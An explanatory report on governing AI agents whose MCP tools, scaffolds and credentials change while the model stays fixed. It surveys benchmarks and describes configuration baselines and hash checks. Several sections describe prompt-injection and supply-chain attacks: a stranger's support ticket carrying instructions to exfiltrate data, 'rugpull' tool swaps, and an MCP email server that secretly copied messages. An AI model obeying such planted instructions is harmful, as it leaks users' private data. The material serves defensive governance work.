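# Governing AI Agents Whose Tools Change While the Model Stays the Same

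## How an agent's tools can change while its model stays the same

An AI agent combines a language model with software tools that let it act, for example by searching the web, editing a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. An organisation that assesses an agent before using it assesses this combination. Someone can later add or rewrite a tool while the model stays the same. The assessment then no longer describes the agent, which may be able to do things it could not do when it was assessed.

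The model is the trained network that produces text and requests to use tools. It stays the same as long as its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or modify something outside the model. The scaffold is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its tool requests. The agent is the model, tools and scaffold together. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) surveys publicly available tools and sorts them by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, for instance by sending money.

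### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight from London to New York next week. This example comes from *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), where a booking system offers tools named FlightSearch, SeatSelection, Reservation and PaymentProcessor. The loop below follows Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which covers its Claude models.

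1. The scaffold sends the model the user's message together with a definition of each tool: a name, a description in plain language, and a schema that lists the inputs. The definitions enter the model's context, meaning the text from which it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface places them in the system prompt, ahead of the operator's own instructions.
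2. The model produces a structured request, here FlightSearch with two cities and a date, and stops.
3. The scaffold reads the request and runs the search. The model runs nothing itself.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model produces either a further request, perhaps for Reservation, or a final answer. The loop goes on until the requests stop or the exchange hits a limit.

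Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operator's scaffold usually gets the results afterwards.

The model receives a tool's definition and its results, but never the code that produces them. Before a call, the model has only the description to go on, so the wording strongly affects how it uses the tool. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Adding a sentence to a description can therefore change when the model calls a tool, even if the code stays the same. Someone can also replace the code and keep the description, in which case the model's context looks the same until a call returns a different result.

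### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to connect each tool to each application by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets one set of tools serve many applications. In MCP, the host is the application the user interacts with, the client is the component inside it that handles a connection, and the server is a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps this design and allows a host to run several clients at once. The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027.

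A client sends "tools/list" to request the definitions of the tools available to it, and "tools/call" to have the server run one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to change over time and to depend on the credentials sent with the request, but not to differ between connections. This last rule arrived with the July revision, which abolished sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It makes an agent's tools easier to record, since two clients with the same credentials should get the same list at the same moment.

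A client may not learn that a server's list of tools has changed. A server that has declared support for change notices "should" send one, which is a weaker requirement than "must". Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) restricts the notice to clients that have opened a subscription and asked for that type of notice. The notice carries no details, so the client has to request the list again to see what changed. If the connection is down when the notice is sent, the notice is lost, because the server does not store missed events, according to a page in the project's Python documentation that is also titled *Subscriptions*. Each list also comes with a period during which the client may treat its copy as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

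The protocol has four types of change notice, which cover the tool list, the prompt list, the list of resources (data that a server makes available) and individual resources. None of them covers a change to the code behind an existing list entry.

Skills, plugins and MCP servers all extend what an agent can do, so they are easy to confuse. Kirschner (2026) explains the difference in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, using a software team's deployment assistant as an example. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material. The assistant's skill contains instructions for when to release software and which checks to run first. The MCP server is a live connection to the deployment platform, with tools for checking its health and undoing a release. A plugin is a package that can hold both.

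A skill relies on tools the agent already has and adds no entry to the tool list. *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (Willison) points out that skills only work where the model can reach a file system and execute commands. But a script inside a skill can do anything the command tool can do, so a reviewer who looks only at the tool list will miss the script. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) states that the common plugin format defines no permission model and no check of trust or origin. Hou, Wang and Blount think this is right because a programming tool and a managed company platform have different responsibilities to their users, but it leaves those checks to each client.

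### Five routes of change

Most simply, the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, can change the tools itself. For example, an engineer adds PaymentProcessor to the flight assistant, which previously had only FlightSearch. The engineer knows about the change, and the settings or the code will normally show it. Whether the people who signed the risk assessment know depends on internal procedures, since nothing in the tool-call loop alerts them. The model's developer receives the new tool's definition with each request, but may still know little about what the payment account behind the tool can do.

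Users can connect tools too. Linking two systems used to require engineers who read the specifications and built in safeguards, but MCP lets users do it without them. Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security and compliance products, describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email, two issue trackers and the customer support system. Each connection is reasonable for the job, but together they give the agent private data, text written by strangers and a way to send information out. A stranger's support ticket could therefore contain instructions to collect the data and upload it. The user knows of every connection but may not recognise the risk they create together. The operator may know of none, unless it restricts or records what users connect. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that most organisations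 now have agents in use without approval, often without their directors' knowledge. They present this as their understanding, not as a measurement.

In the third route, someone other than the operator or user changes a tool but keeps its name. At first, only whoever made the change knows about it. Errico and colleagues use the term "rugpull" for an attacker who changes a server after people have come to trust it. They also report an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every outgoing message to attackers. To the model, such a tool can look like any other email tool, with an ordinary definition and result. A listing in the official MCP registry does not protect against such changes because, by their account, publishers only have to prove that they own the code repository or the web domain.

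Most such changes are probably harmless, but they reach the agent the same way harmful ones do. According to Anthropic's *What should I build*, both servers and plugins can update without Anthropic's involvement, and when a server's owner adds tools, plugins that refer to that server pick them up automatically. The document mentions automated screening for updates to the plugin itself, but not for changes to the tools behind it.

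A fourth route is to widen the agent's permissions or credentials without changing its existing tools. If an administrator replaces a read-only database account with one that can also write, the agent's query tool can now delete records. Sometimes the tool list grows too, since a server may show more tools to a caller with broader rights. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made it easier to widen rights in small steps by adding "incremental scope consent" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). General-purpose tools make these changes harder to track. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool with the user's login, or through code execution with an access token. In the last two cases, a password or token is enough to open the Drive, and no Drive tool appears on the list. The person who grants the credential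 knows about the change, but may work in another department or not realise that an agent uses the account.

Finally, the agent can find or write a tool itself. The Python documentation for MCP gives the example of a notebook server with a tool called "enable_search". When an agent calls it, the server adds a search tool and announces the new list. This seems to conflict with the specification, under which a list must not vary as a side effect of other requests on the connection, although the server does add the tool for every client. One agent's call therefore changes the tools of all the others. Separate services for finding tools by task are also emerging. Hou and colleagues describe Agentic Resource Discovery, an open protocol that lets a client search for available resources that suit its task.

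An agent that can execute code needs no catalogue of tools, because it can write and run its own scripts. Stein warns that agents which build their own tools expand what they can do without human effort, and that tool creation may outgrow human oversight. Such a change may happen without anyone knowing at the time. People can then learn of it only from the scaffold's log, if the operator keeps one and somebody reads it.

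### Action space, capability, permission and tendency

Discussions of tool changes often run four things together. They come apart quite easily in the case of the flight assistant.

An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools make possible, whether or not the agent performs them well. Once the operator connects PaymentProcessor, the assistant's action space includes making payments, even if the assistant has never made one.

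Capability is what the agent can actually accomplish, and it depends on the model, scaffold and tools together. An assistant with a web browser has every airline's website in its action space but may still fail to select a seat. Capability can also differ between two tools with the same function. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the company's published tool definitions for tasks such as file editing, and it reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Replacing one tool with another can therefore make the agent better or worse at its work even when the action space stays the same.

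Permission is what the agent's credentials and the scaffold's rules allow it to do. The assistant may have the payment tool and use it competently while the scaffold holds every payment above £500 until a person confirms it. Removing that rule gives the assistant more permission without changing its tools or its model. Users of the coding agent Claude Code, for example, can switch off its requests for confirmation. Stein counts this setting as part of an agent's autonomy, which depends on its configuration and not on which tools it has. Permission in this technical sense is also narrower than legal authority, since a working company card does not show that the company agreed to the purchase. Blycha and colleagues argue that an organisation's own runtime rules can fix what an agent can reach without establishing whose authority it acts under.

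The last of the four is the model's tendency to choose one action over others when several are possible. If the only remaining fare is above the budget, one model will ask the user and another will book it. According to Stein, the underlying model determines the tendency towards harmful behaviour, and the tools determine whether harm can follow from it. A model inclined to overspend cannot do so while it can only search. But tools also affect how the model behaves, because their descriptions enter its context and influence its output. The same model can therefore behave differently when it is given a new tool, so the fact that the model has not changed is weak evidence that the agent will go on acting as it did.

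### Standards, profiles, certificates and laws

Several kinds of documents govern such agents. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for artificial intelligence, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how a particular product performs. A risk profile, such as NIST AI 600-1 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies a general risk framework to one kind of technology or use. A certificate is an auditing body's written statement that what it examined met a named standard. A product law, such as the EU AI Act, sets binding conditions for putting a product on the market or using it, and public authorities can enforce them.

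## How much tools change what an agent can do

Whether a new tool calls for a new assessment depends partly on how much difference tools make, and the measurements vary widely. On one hard exam, recent models score 4 to 11 percentage points higher with tools than without. Long tool lists can lower an agent's performance. A payment tool lets an agent make payments it couldn't make before, a change that exam scores don't measure.

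### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such improvements on one scale. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. These techniques help with different tasks, and it is hard to say whether ten points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten points on a knowledge quiz. The review therefore converts each improvement into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is calculated in four steps:

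1. Take a model with training compute C and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute and the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach that second score without the technique.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

If a web browser helps a model as much as five times the training would, the CEG is 5.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that Schick and colleagues trained to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Davidson and colleagues estimate its training compute at 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A model without tools would therefore need more than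 GPT-3's compute to match Toolformer on these tests, so C′/C is greater than (3.1 × 10²³)/(1.5 × 10²²), or about 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model with about 7 times its compute. It showed no significant gain in translation, although it had a translator. Depending on the task, the gain from the same five tools ranged from nothing to the equivalent of more than a twentyfold increase in training compute.

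Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer further to use its tools, so it is not a pure case of an unchanged model. Neither is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser from about 6,200 human demonstrations and has a CEG of about 13 on a question-answering test. The extra training took only around 0.1% of the original compute for Toolformer and 0.01% for WebGPT, but it changed the weights. An operator who connects a tool to a finished model does no such training.

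The prompting and scaffolding results in the review come from methods that leave the model itself unchanged. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion version without them on a set of language tests, which gives a CEG above 26. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a CEG of about 9 on two mathematics tests, though Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models. Only the third method, LATS, comes close to a tool change. It is a scaffold that lets a model try actions, such as running code it has written, and search for the best sequence. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on a programming test. GPT-4 used roughly ten times as much training compute, so the CEG is above 10, but LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per answer.

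Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. They ran no experiments and relied on one paper per technique. Two of their comparisons, including Toolformer's, involve models from different families, which differ in more than compute. Some of the larger models were undertrained for their size, which makes the techniques look better than they are. Researchers may also have chosen tests on which their own technique does especially well. A technique that helps only a little can still have a high CEG if more training barely improves performance on the task. Davidson and colleagues still think the estimates together suggest that cheap techniques can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training, and sometimes more.

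The measure cannot be applied when a task is impossible without the tool. Boiko and colleagues, for example, connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware documentation, code execution and a liquid-handling robot, and the resulting agent synthesised several chemicals. No amount of extra training would let a model without a robot do this, so C′ does not exist.

Because later techniques can raise a model's abilities, Davidson and colleagues advise developers to test for dangerous capabilities with the best techniques available and to treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy used such a buffer, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and a danger threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. Davidson and colleagues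 add that the buffer could be smaller if developers monitor how people use the model and respond to problems. Their proposal concerns a developer's decision to release a model, but an operator can leave a similar margin when approving an agent. This margin helps if a later tool makes the agent somewhat better at what it already does, but helps much less if the tool adds an action that the agent could not attempt during the assessment.

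### The same model with and without tools

Developers now publish scores for the same model with and without tools. Comparing these scores comes much closer to measuring the effect of a tool change than most of the 2023 estimates did. A common test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, and from a table by the trade publication R&D World (2026), which draws on the developers' documents.

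| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | R&D World |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Anthropic |

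Tools help all six models, but they tend to help the stronger ones less. Stronger models have fewer wrong answers left to correct, but this explains only part of the difference, since tools also removed a smaller share of Fable 5.1's errors (about 10%) than of GPT-5.5's (about 18%). Stronger models may already know or work out more of what a search would have told them. The evidence for a trend is thin because it covers only six models from two developers, whose test settings may differ. Fable 5.1 is also no longer current, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

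The gain is smaller still on ArXivMath, a test of 49 problems from recent mathematical research. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Each problem was run four times, so the difference is five correct answers out of 196. Anthropic warns that the training data may have included some of the research papers behind the problems.

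"With tools" covers more than one change. A summary of the Mythos Preview results, which shares the title *Humanity's Last Exam* with the test, lists web search, page retrieval, code execution and calls to tools from within code. The scaffold also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens (word fragments) so the model could work through up to 3 million. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much each part contributed. A search tool can also find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked known sources, had another model read every transcript, and marked answers as wrong when it confirmed that the model had found them this way.

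These tests probably understate what tools do for an agent, because a model can attempt an exam question without any. Other tests have no tool-free score for comparison. On OSWorld 2.0, where the model has to operate a computer, Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of tasks. It would complete none without a tool for operating the computer, so the relevant comparison for an operator who adds one is between zero and 41.7%.

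### The same model in different scaffolds

Other researchers keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold, which many of them call a "harness". Scaffolds differ in tools, instructions, memory and checks on the result, so these studies are better evidence of how much an agent can change while its model stays the same than of what any one tool contributes.

The same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several languages, ran models in four scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of the tasks on the first attempt in Anthropic's Claude Code, but 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic trains its models on its own tool definitions, which may explain part of the gap. GLM-5.1, by contrast, varied by less than one point across the scaffolds. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Starace that tested five models in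 three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Changing the scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) is more sceptical. It discusses a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one model's scores ranged over 27.4 points across five scaffolds. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so part of the range reflects how well the researchers connected each scaffold. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, changing the scaffold moved scores by 4.9 points and changing the model moved them by 16.8. Most of these studies also ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. An agent's score varies from run to run even if nothing changes, so it is unclear how much of a difference comes from the scaffold. This variation is a good reason to distrust small differences, but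 it seems unlikely to explain gaps of more than 20 points.

Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve is also contested. *Beyond the Model* (2026) measured how much two elaborate scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent, improved on a minimal one when fixing real software faults. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands added 13.6 points and SWE-agent 9.6. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, they added 5.5 and 4.1. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark in which weaker models were likewise more sensitive to the scaffold. But according to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a ten-model comparison by Hu and colleagues found that gains shrank with stronger models only when fixing reported faults, and grew on open-ended software work. In *PolyWorkBench*, too, the strong Opus 4.8 was far more sensitive to the scaffold than GLM-5.1. An operator therefore cannot assume that a strong model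 will perform the same in every scaffold.

More elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of software faults when run in SWE-agent and 38.8% when run in Agentless, a deliberately simple scaffold. The survey attributes a scaffold's success more to the design of its interface with the model than to its number of features.

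Scaffolds can affect whether an agent follows rules as well as whether it completes tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on compliance with banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each combination. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% between scaffolds. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, the best of the four models, and 82.1% when it could reach the bank's policy only through a search tool, the worst of the four. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference. The evidence that the effect depends on the model is suggestive (p = 0.07), so the exact rankings mean little. An operator might still move a policy document behind a search tool to save space, without thinking of the change as a risk.

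Safeguards around a model can change its performance too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable's safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. Each score has a standard error of at most two points. Removing a restriction can improve an agent's results even if the agent gains no new tool.

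### When more tools make an agent worse

A longer tool list can lower performance. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three models a user's request and a list of 10, 50 or 100 tools, and counted how often each model picked the right one. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 98.4% of the time with 10 tools and 88.2% with 100, so its error rate rose about sevenfold. The other two models' accuracy fell by similar amounts. All three models are small and now old, and newer ones may do better. *ComplexMCP* (2026) added irrelevant tools to the lists of four models, including Claude Opus 4, and reports that success rates fell for several but not all of them.

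Part of the problem is that every tool's definition takes up space in the model's context. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that the definitions of 120 tools for managing a cloud network took up more than 166,000 tokens in two of Alibaba's Qwen models, or about 1,400 per tool. With this many tools, one of the models needed over 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. As the definitions filled more of the context, the models made more faulty calls. They also failed more often to call any tool when they should have, in 19% of cases, up from 8%. A missing call could matter for safety if the tool checks a payment or asks for approval.

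Similarity between tools also matters. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) built a registry of 100 artificial tools with several kinds of distraction. Some are near-duplicates, such as "search_emails" and "search_email_ids". Others are related to the task but wrong for it, such as a tool that creates a calendar event when the user wants to change one. A tool can also be the right one but called too early, such as when the model tries to update an event before looking up its identifier. Some distractions are risky, such as tools that send or delete emails. Choosing the wrong search tool usually wastes a few seconds, but deleting a file by mistake may destroy it. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that also found lower accuracy when tool lists grew or similar tools were added.

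Many scaffolds try to avoid the problem by searching a larger library and showing the model only the tools that seem relevant. This saves space, but similar tools still cause confusion. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) enlarged a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 and found that accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell. The paper attributes this to similar tools crowding each other out of the search results. Two calculators for heat and energy may differ only in their assumptions, and the search may return the wrong one. If it returns both, the model still has to tell them apart.

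Removing tools can also improve an agent's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists an agent from the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it went from 15 tools to 2, with the same model. This is a single case, but it is a reason not to assume that removing a tool is safe, since the agent may become more capable with the tools that remain. A successful test of a new tool also does not show that the agent still performs its old tasks as well as before.

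### Why one new tool can add several capabilities

Suppose an agent has 40 tools, which form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. A 41st tool adds 40 pairs, one with each existing tool, and 780 triples, one with each existing pair. Someone who approves that tool therefore approves 820 new combinations of two or three tools, not counting longer chains or the order in which the agent uses them.

Most of these combinations do nothing new. A currency converter and an image resizer can be on the same list without affecting each other. Two tools usually combine only when one supplies something the other needs. The registry in *ToolChoiceConfusion* makes these links explicit by listing the information each tool requires and produces. If a new payment tool requires an account number and only three of the 40 existing tools can supply one, most of the 40 new pairs can be ruled out. Permissions rule out more, and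 some chains are too long or too difficult for the model to complete.

The remaining combinations can matter a great deal. For example, if the flight assistant from the previous section can already search for flights and read the user's email, adding PaymentProcessor lets it buy tickets and also pay invoices that arrive in the inbox, including forged ones. The engineer who added the tool may have had only the tickets in mind. Nobody has to program the assistant to pay invoices, because the model can use one tool's result in its next request.

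Some capabilities and risks require a combination of three or more tools. The chemistry agent that Boiko and colleagues built could plan a synthesis with its search tool alone, but it needed the code tool and the robot to carry one out. Errico and colleagues warn about agents that combine access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Adding the last of these three creates the risk, even if that tool looks harmless on its own. Stein also notes that some agent actions cause harm only in combination.

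Counting tools can also understate how much an agent's abilities change. A browser or code execution tool adds one entry to the list, but it can do the work of many narrower tools. Adding either one to a set of 40 tools gives 820 possible pairs, as adding a currency converter would, but far more of those pairs could matter.

This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues, who suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, so that two techniques with a CEG of 10 each would give less than 100 together. But they mean techniques that improve the same task, where the second has fewer errors left to correct. A chain of tools can make a new task possible, and the whole gain may come when the last tool is added.

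### What kinds of tools agents are gaining

Stein provides the broadest data on which tools are available to agents, covering the period from November 2024, when the Model Context Protocol (MCP) appeared, to February 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates, projects that no user had marked as a favourite and pages that only discussed MCP, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. As a check, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning classified samples of 100. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on this question, and 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose, like a browser, or narrow, like a connection to one service.

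Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over these 16 months. They make up only 36% of published tools, so their high share of use reflects which servers people install, especially the popularity of tools for operating browsers and computers. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of use. Servers that can make payments are a small part of the total, but their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

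AI systems also increasingly help write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's history, such as a co-author label or a settings file. This method misses code copied from a chatbot, so the true share is probably higher. Although AI assistance does not make a tool unsafe, it makes tools easier to produce, so operators can expect to see more of them.

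"Use" in these figures means downloads from the two main public package libraries for JavaScript and Python. Stein could match download counts to only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. Together, these servers have 42,498 tools. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, however many times the tools are called, if at all. If someone installs a server with 30 tools and only reads files with it, that counts as 30 uses, including one for each tool that deletes or sends things.

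The download counts leave out copies that companies store internally, servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections that chatbots offer. Stein concludes that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Smithery, which counts uses of its servers, including remote ones, provides a partial check. Software and IT tools made up 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads, so the downloads lean somewhat towards programmers. The shift to action tools is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in what people connect to their agents, but 65% is not the share of agents' tool calls.

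The study also provides little information about how often existing tools change. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and February 2026 for newer ones. If a server's developers rewrote half its tools the following week, the data would look the same as if they had changed nothing.

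## Recording an agent's tools and noticing when they change

An operator can only tell that an agent's tools have changed if it has a record of what they were before. Software engineers have kept such records for decades, under the name configuration management, and most of their methods also work for agents. Tools that another company runs are harder to track, because the supplier can change what a tool does without changing anything the operator has recorded.

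### The four functions of configuration management

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) starts from four functions that established software standards share. Identification lists every part of a system and gives each version its own label. Change control requires someone with the authority to approve a change before it takes effect. Status accounting tracks which version of each part is in draft, approved, in use or retired. An audit compares the record with the running system.

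An engineer who adds a payment tool to a flight assistant without telling anyone has bypassed change control. An auditor can still find the tool later, but needs a configuration baseline to compare the assistant with. This baseline is the approved, dated record of an agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory settings.

### A sample baseline

Suppose a retailer has an agent that helps its support staff answer customers. One of the agent's three tools runs on an outside software supplier's server. The entries below are invented, and the hashes, which are short codes calculated from each tool's definition, are abbreviated.

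| Field | search_help | look_up_order | draft_reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Searches help articles | Returns the details of an order | Saves a draft that a person reads and sends |
| Run by | Retailer | Outside supplier | Retailer |
| Version | 2.3.0 | 1.8.1, as reported by the supplier | 1.0.4 |
| Owner | Help-centre editor | Order systems manager | Support team leader |
| Credentials | None | Read-only account for the order system | Account that can save drafts but not send them |
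| Data reached | Published articles | Names, addresses and purchases of all customers | Customer's message and the draft |
| Description hash | 9f3a… | 41c7… | d20e… |
| Date approved | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |

The same baseline records the exact model version, the text of the agent's instructions, the rule that only staff can send replies, and the setting that prevents the agent from keeping memory between conversations. The baseline has a number so that log entries can refer to it.

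The owner is a person at the retailer who is responsible for the tool, even if a supplier runs it. Credentials and data have their own rows because a tool's description can mislead readers about what the tool can access. For example, the description of look_up_order mentions one order, but the account the tool uses can open any customer's order.

The credentials row also shows why this agent is fairly safe. It reads messages from strangers and has access to private data, two of the three conditions that Errico and colleagues warn about. It lacks the third, a way to send information out, only because a person sends the replies. If an administrator allowed the drafting account to send email, the agent might be able to send messages itself while its tool list stayed the same. Comparing the account's current rights with the baseline would reveal the new permission.

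### How a change to one part affects the others

Quessadda-Vial, of the consultancy PwC, proposes ACM as a common way to keep such records for agents built with different software. ACM treats each prompt, tool, model, policy and workflow as a typed item. Nobody can edit an approved revision of an item. Any change creates a new revision with its own identifier, and the old one stays on file. A baseline is a fixed set of exact revisions. It lets the operator reconstruct what the agent consisted of on an earlier date, which may also matter as evidence under the EU AI Act. Records of the agent's actions link to these revisions but cannot alter them.

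ACM also records which items depend on which. The type of each link determines what happens when an item changes. A "blocking" link passes the impact on and can make the dependent item ineligible for use until someone reassesses it. A "warning" link passes on a notice but does not determine whether the item may be used. "Informational" and "none" links are recorded but pass nothing on.

Suppose the supplier releases a new version of look_up_order, and the retailer also has a complaints workflow that relies on the support agent. If the links between them pass impact on, ACM proceeds as follows:

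1. It marks the new revision of look_up_order as "local", which means that the change happened there.
2. It follows the links to items that depend on the tool, and marks the support agent as "propagated".
3. It follows the links from the support agent, and marks the complaints workflow as well.
4. It continues until another pass changes nothing, and only then works out which items are still eligible for use.

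The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many items and a mark can only become more serious. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the software follows the links. A check limited to direct dependants would stop after the support agent and miss the complaints workflow.

Quessadda-Vial tested ACM on 27 scenarios in each of three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK). Some scenarios contained deliberate faults, such as missing dependencies or unauthorised behaviour, which the software was supposed to report. All 27 eventually gave the expected results in all three frameworks, but two first exposed inconsistencies between the specification and the prototype, which led to changes in ACM's rules. The rules, the software and the expected results all came from the same study, so the tests show that the software follows the rules but not that the rules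 are right.

A second set of tests measured how far changes spread through a configuration of 11 items. A local change affected 2 items and a change of model affected 5. The results were identical in all three frameworks, so the nine cases cover three different changes. ACM reduced the number of items to inspect by 62% to 85%, though nobody measured whether this saved reviewers time. In a separate configuration of 13 items, a check of direct dependants found 6 of the 9 affected items, while ACM found all 9. Quessadda-Vial built this configuration to contain indirect dependencies, so the result does not show how often real agents have them.

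ACM does not yet cover MCP or long-term memory management, and nobody has tried it on a large industrial system. It also depends on complete records. CrewAI determines part of an agent's structure only while the agent runs, so the adapter that translates CrewAI's configuration for ACM had to supply the missing links. If nobody has recorded that one tool's output can serve as another's input, ACM has no link to follow between them. It would mark the agent as affected, but a reviewer would still have to work out which combinations of tools matter.

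### When a supplier changes an approved tool

Change control works only for changes that pass through the operator. A supplier can alter an approved tool at any time, and MCP does little to help the operator notice. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats published in March, found that MCP had no built-in way to verify a tool's definition and that clients did not alert users when one changed. Subscribing to MCP's change notices helps only partly, because they don't cover the code behind a tool.

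*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the largest count of such changes, based on a download of the entire public MCP registry in August. The registry held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of these 8,900, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address at some point, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, meaning that the description or destination changed while all the identifiers stayed the same. Most of the servers with silent changes had reworded their description, which is often harmless. But 370 servers, or 4.2% of the 8,900, had moved their network address to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

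These figures do not show how often tools change, because the registry contains no tool definitions. The census covers only the information advertised about each server, so a supplier could rewrite every tool on a server without the change appearing in this data. The percentages also exclude servers with only one version. When those are included, the 4,547 servers that changed are about 21% of the registry.

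Half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they were published, so an approval can be out of date within hours. Malicious changes seem to be much rarer. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, although it would miss disguised ones. For most operators, an unreviewed ordinary update is probably a more common problem than an attack.

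An 89-day study of an MCP registry, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), found that rechecking only the tools that have changed most often in the past, as an operator with hundreds of tools might want to do, misses part of what needs rechecking. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and also checking everything at intervals.

### What a hash of the description detects

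A hash function turns text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small edit almost certainly gives a different one. The retailer can therefore store the hash of each approved definition and compare it with the hash of the definition it receives later.

Suppose the approved description of look_up_order is "Returns the status, items and delivery address of an order." The supplier then adds "Always call this tool before replying." The agent may now open customer records in conversations that have nothing to do with an order. Because the edit changes the hash, the scaffold can withhold the tool until its owner has read the new text. Correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash, so a person or another program has to judge whether the edit matters.

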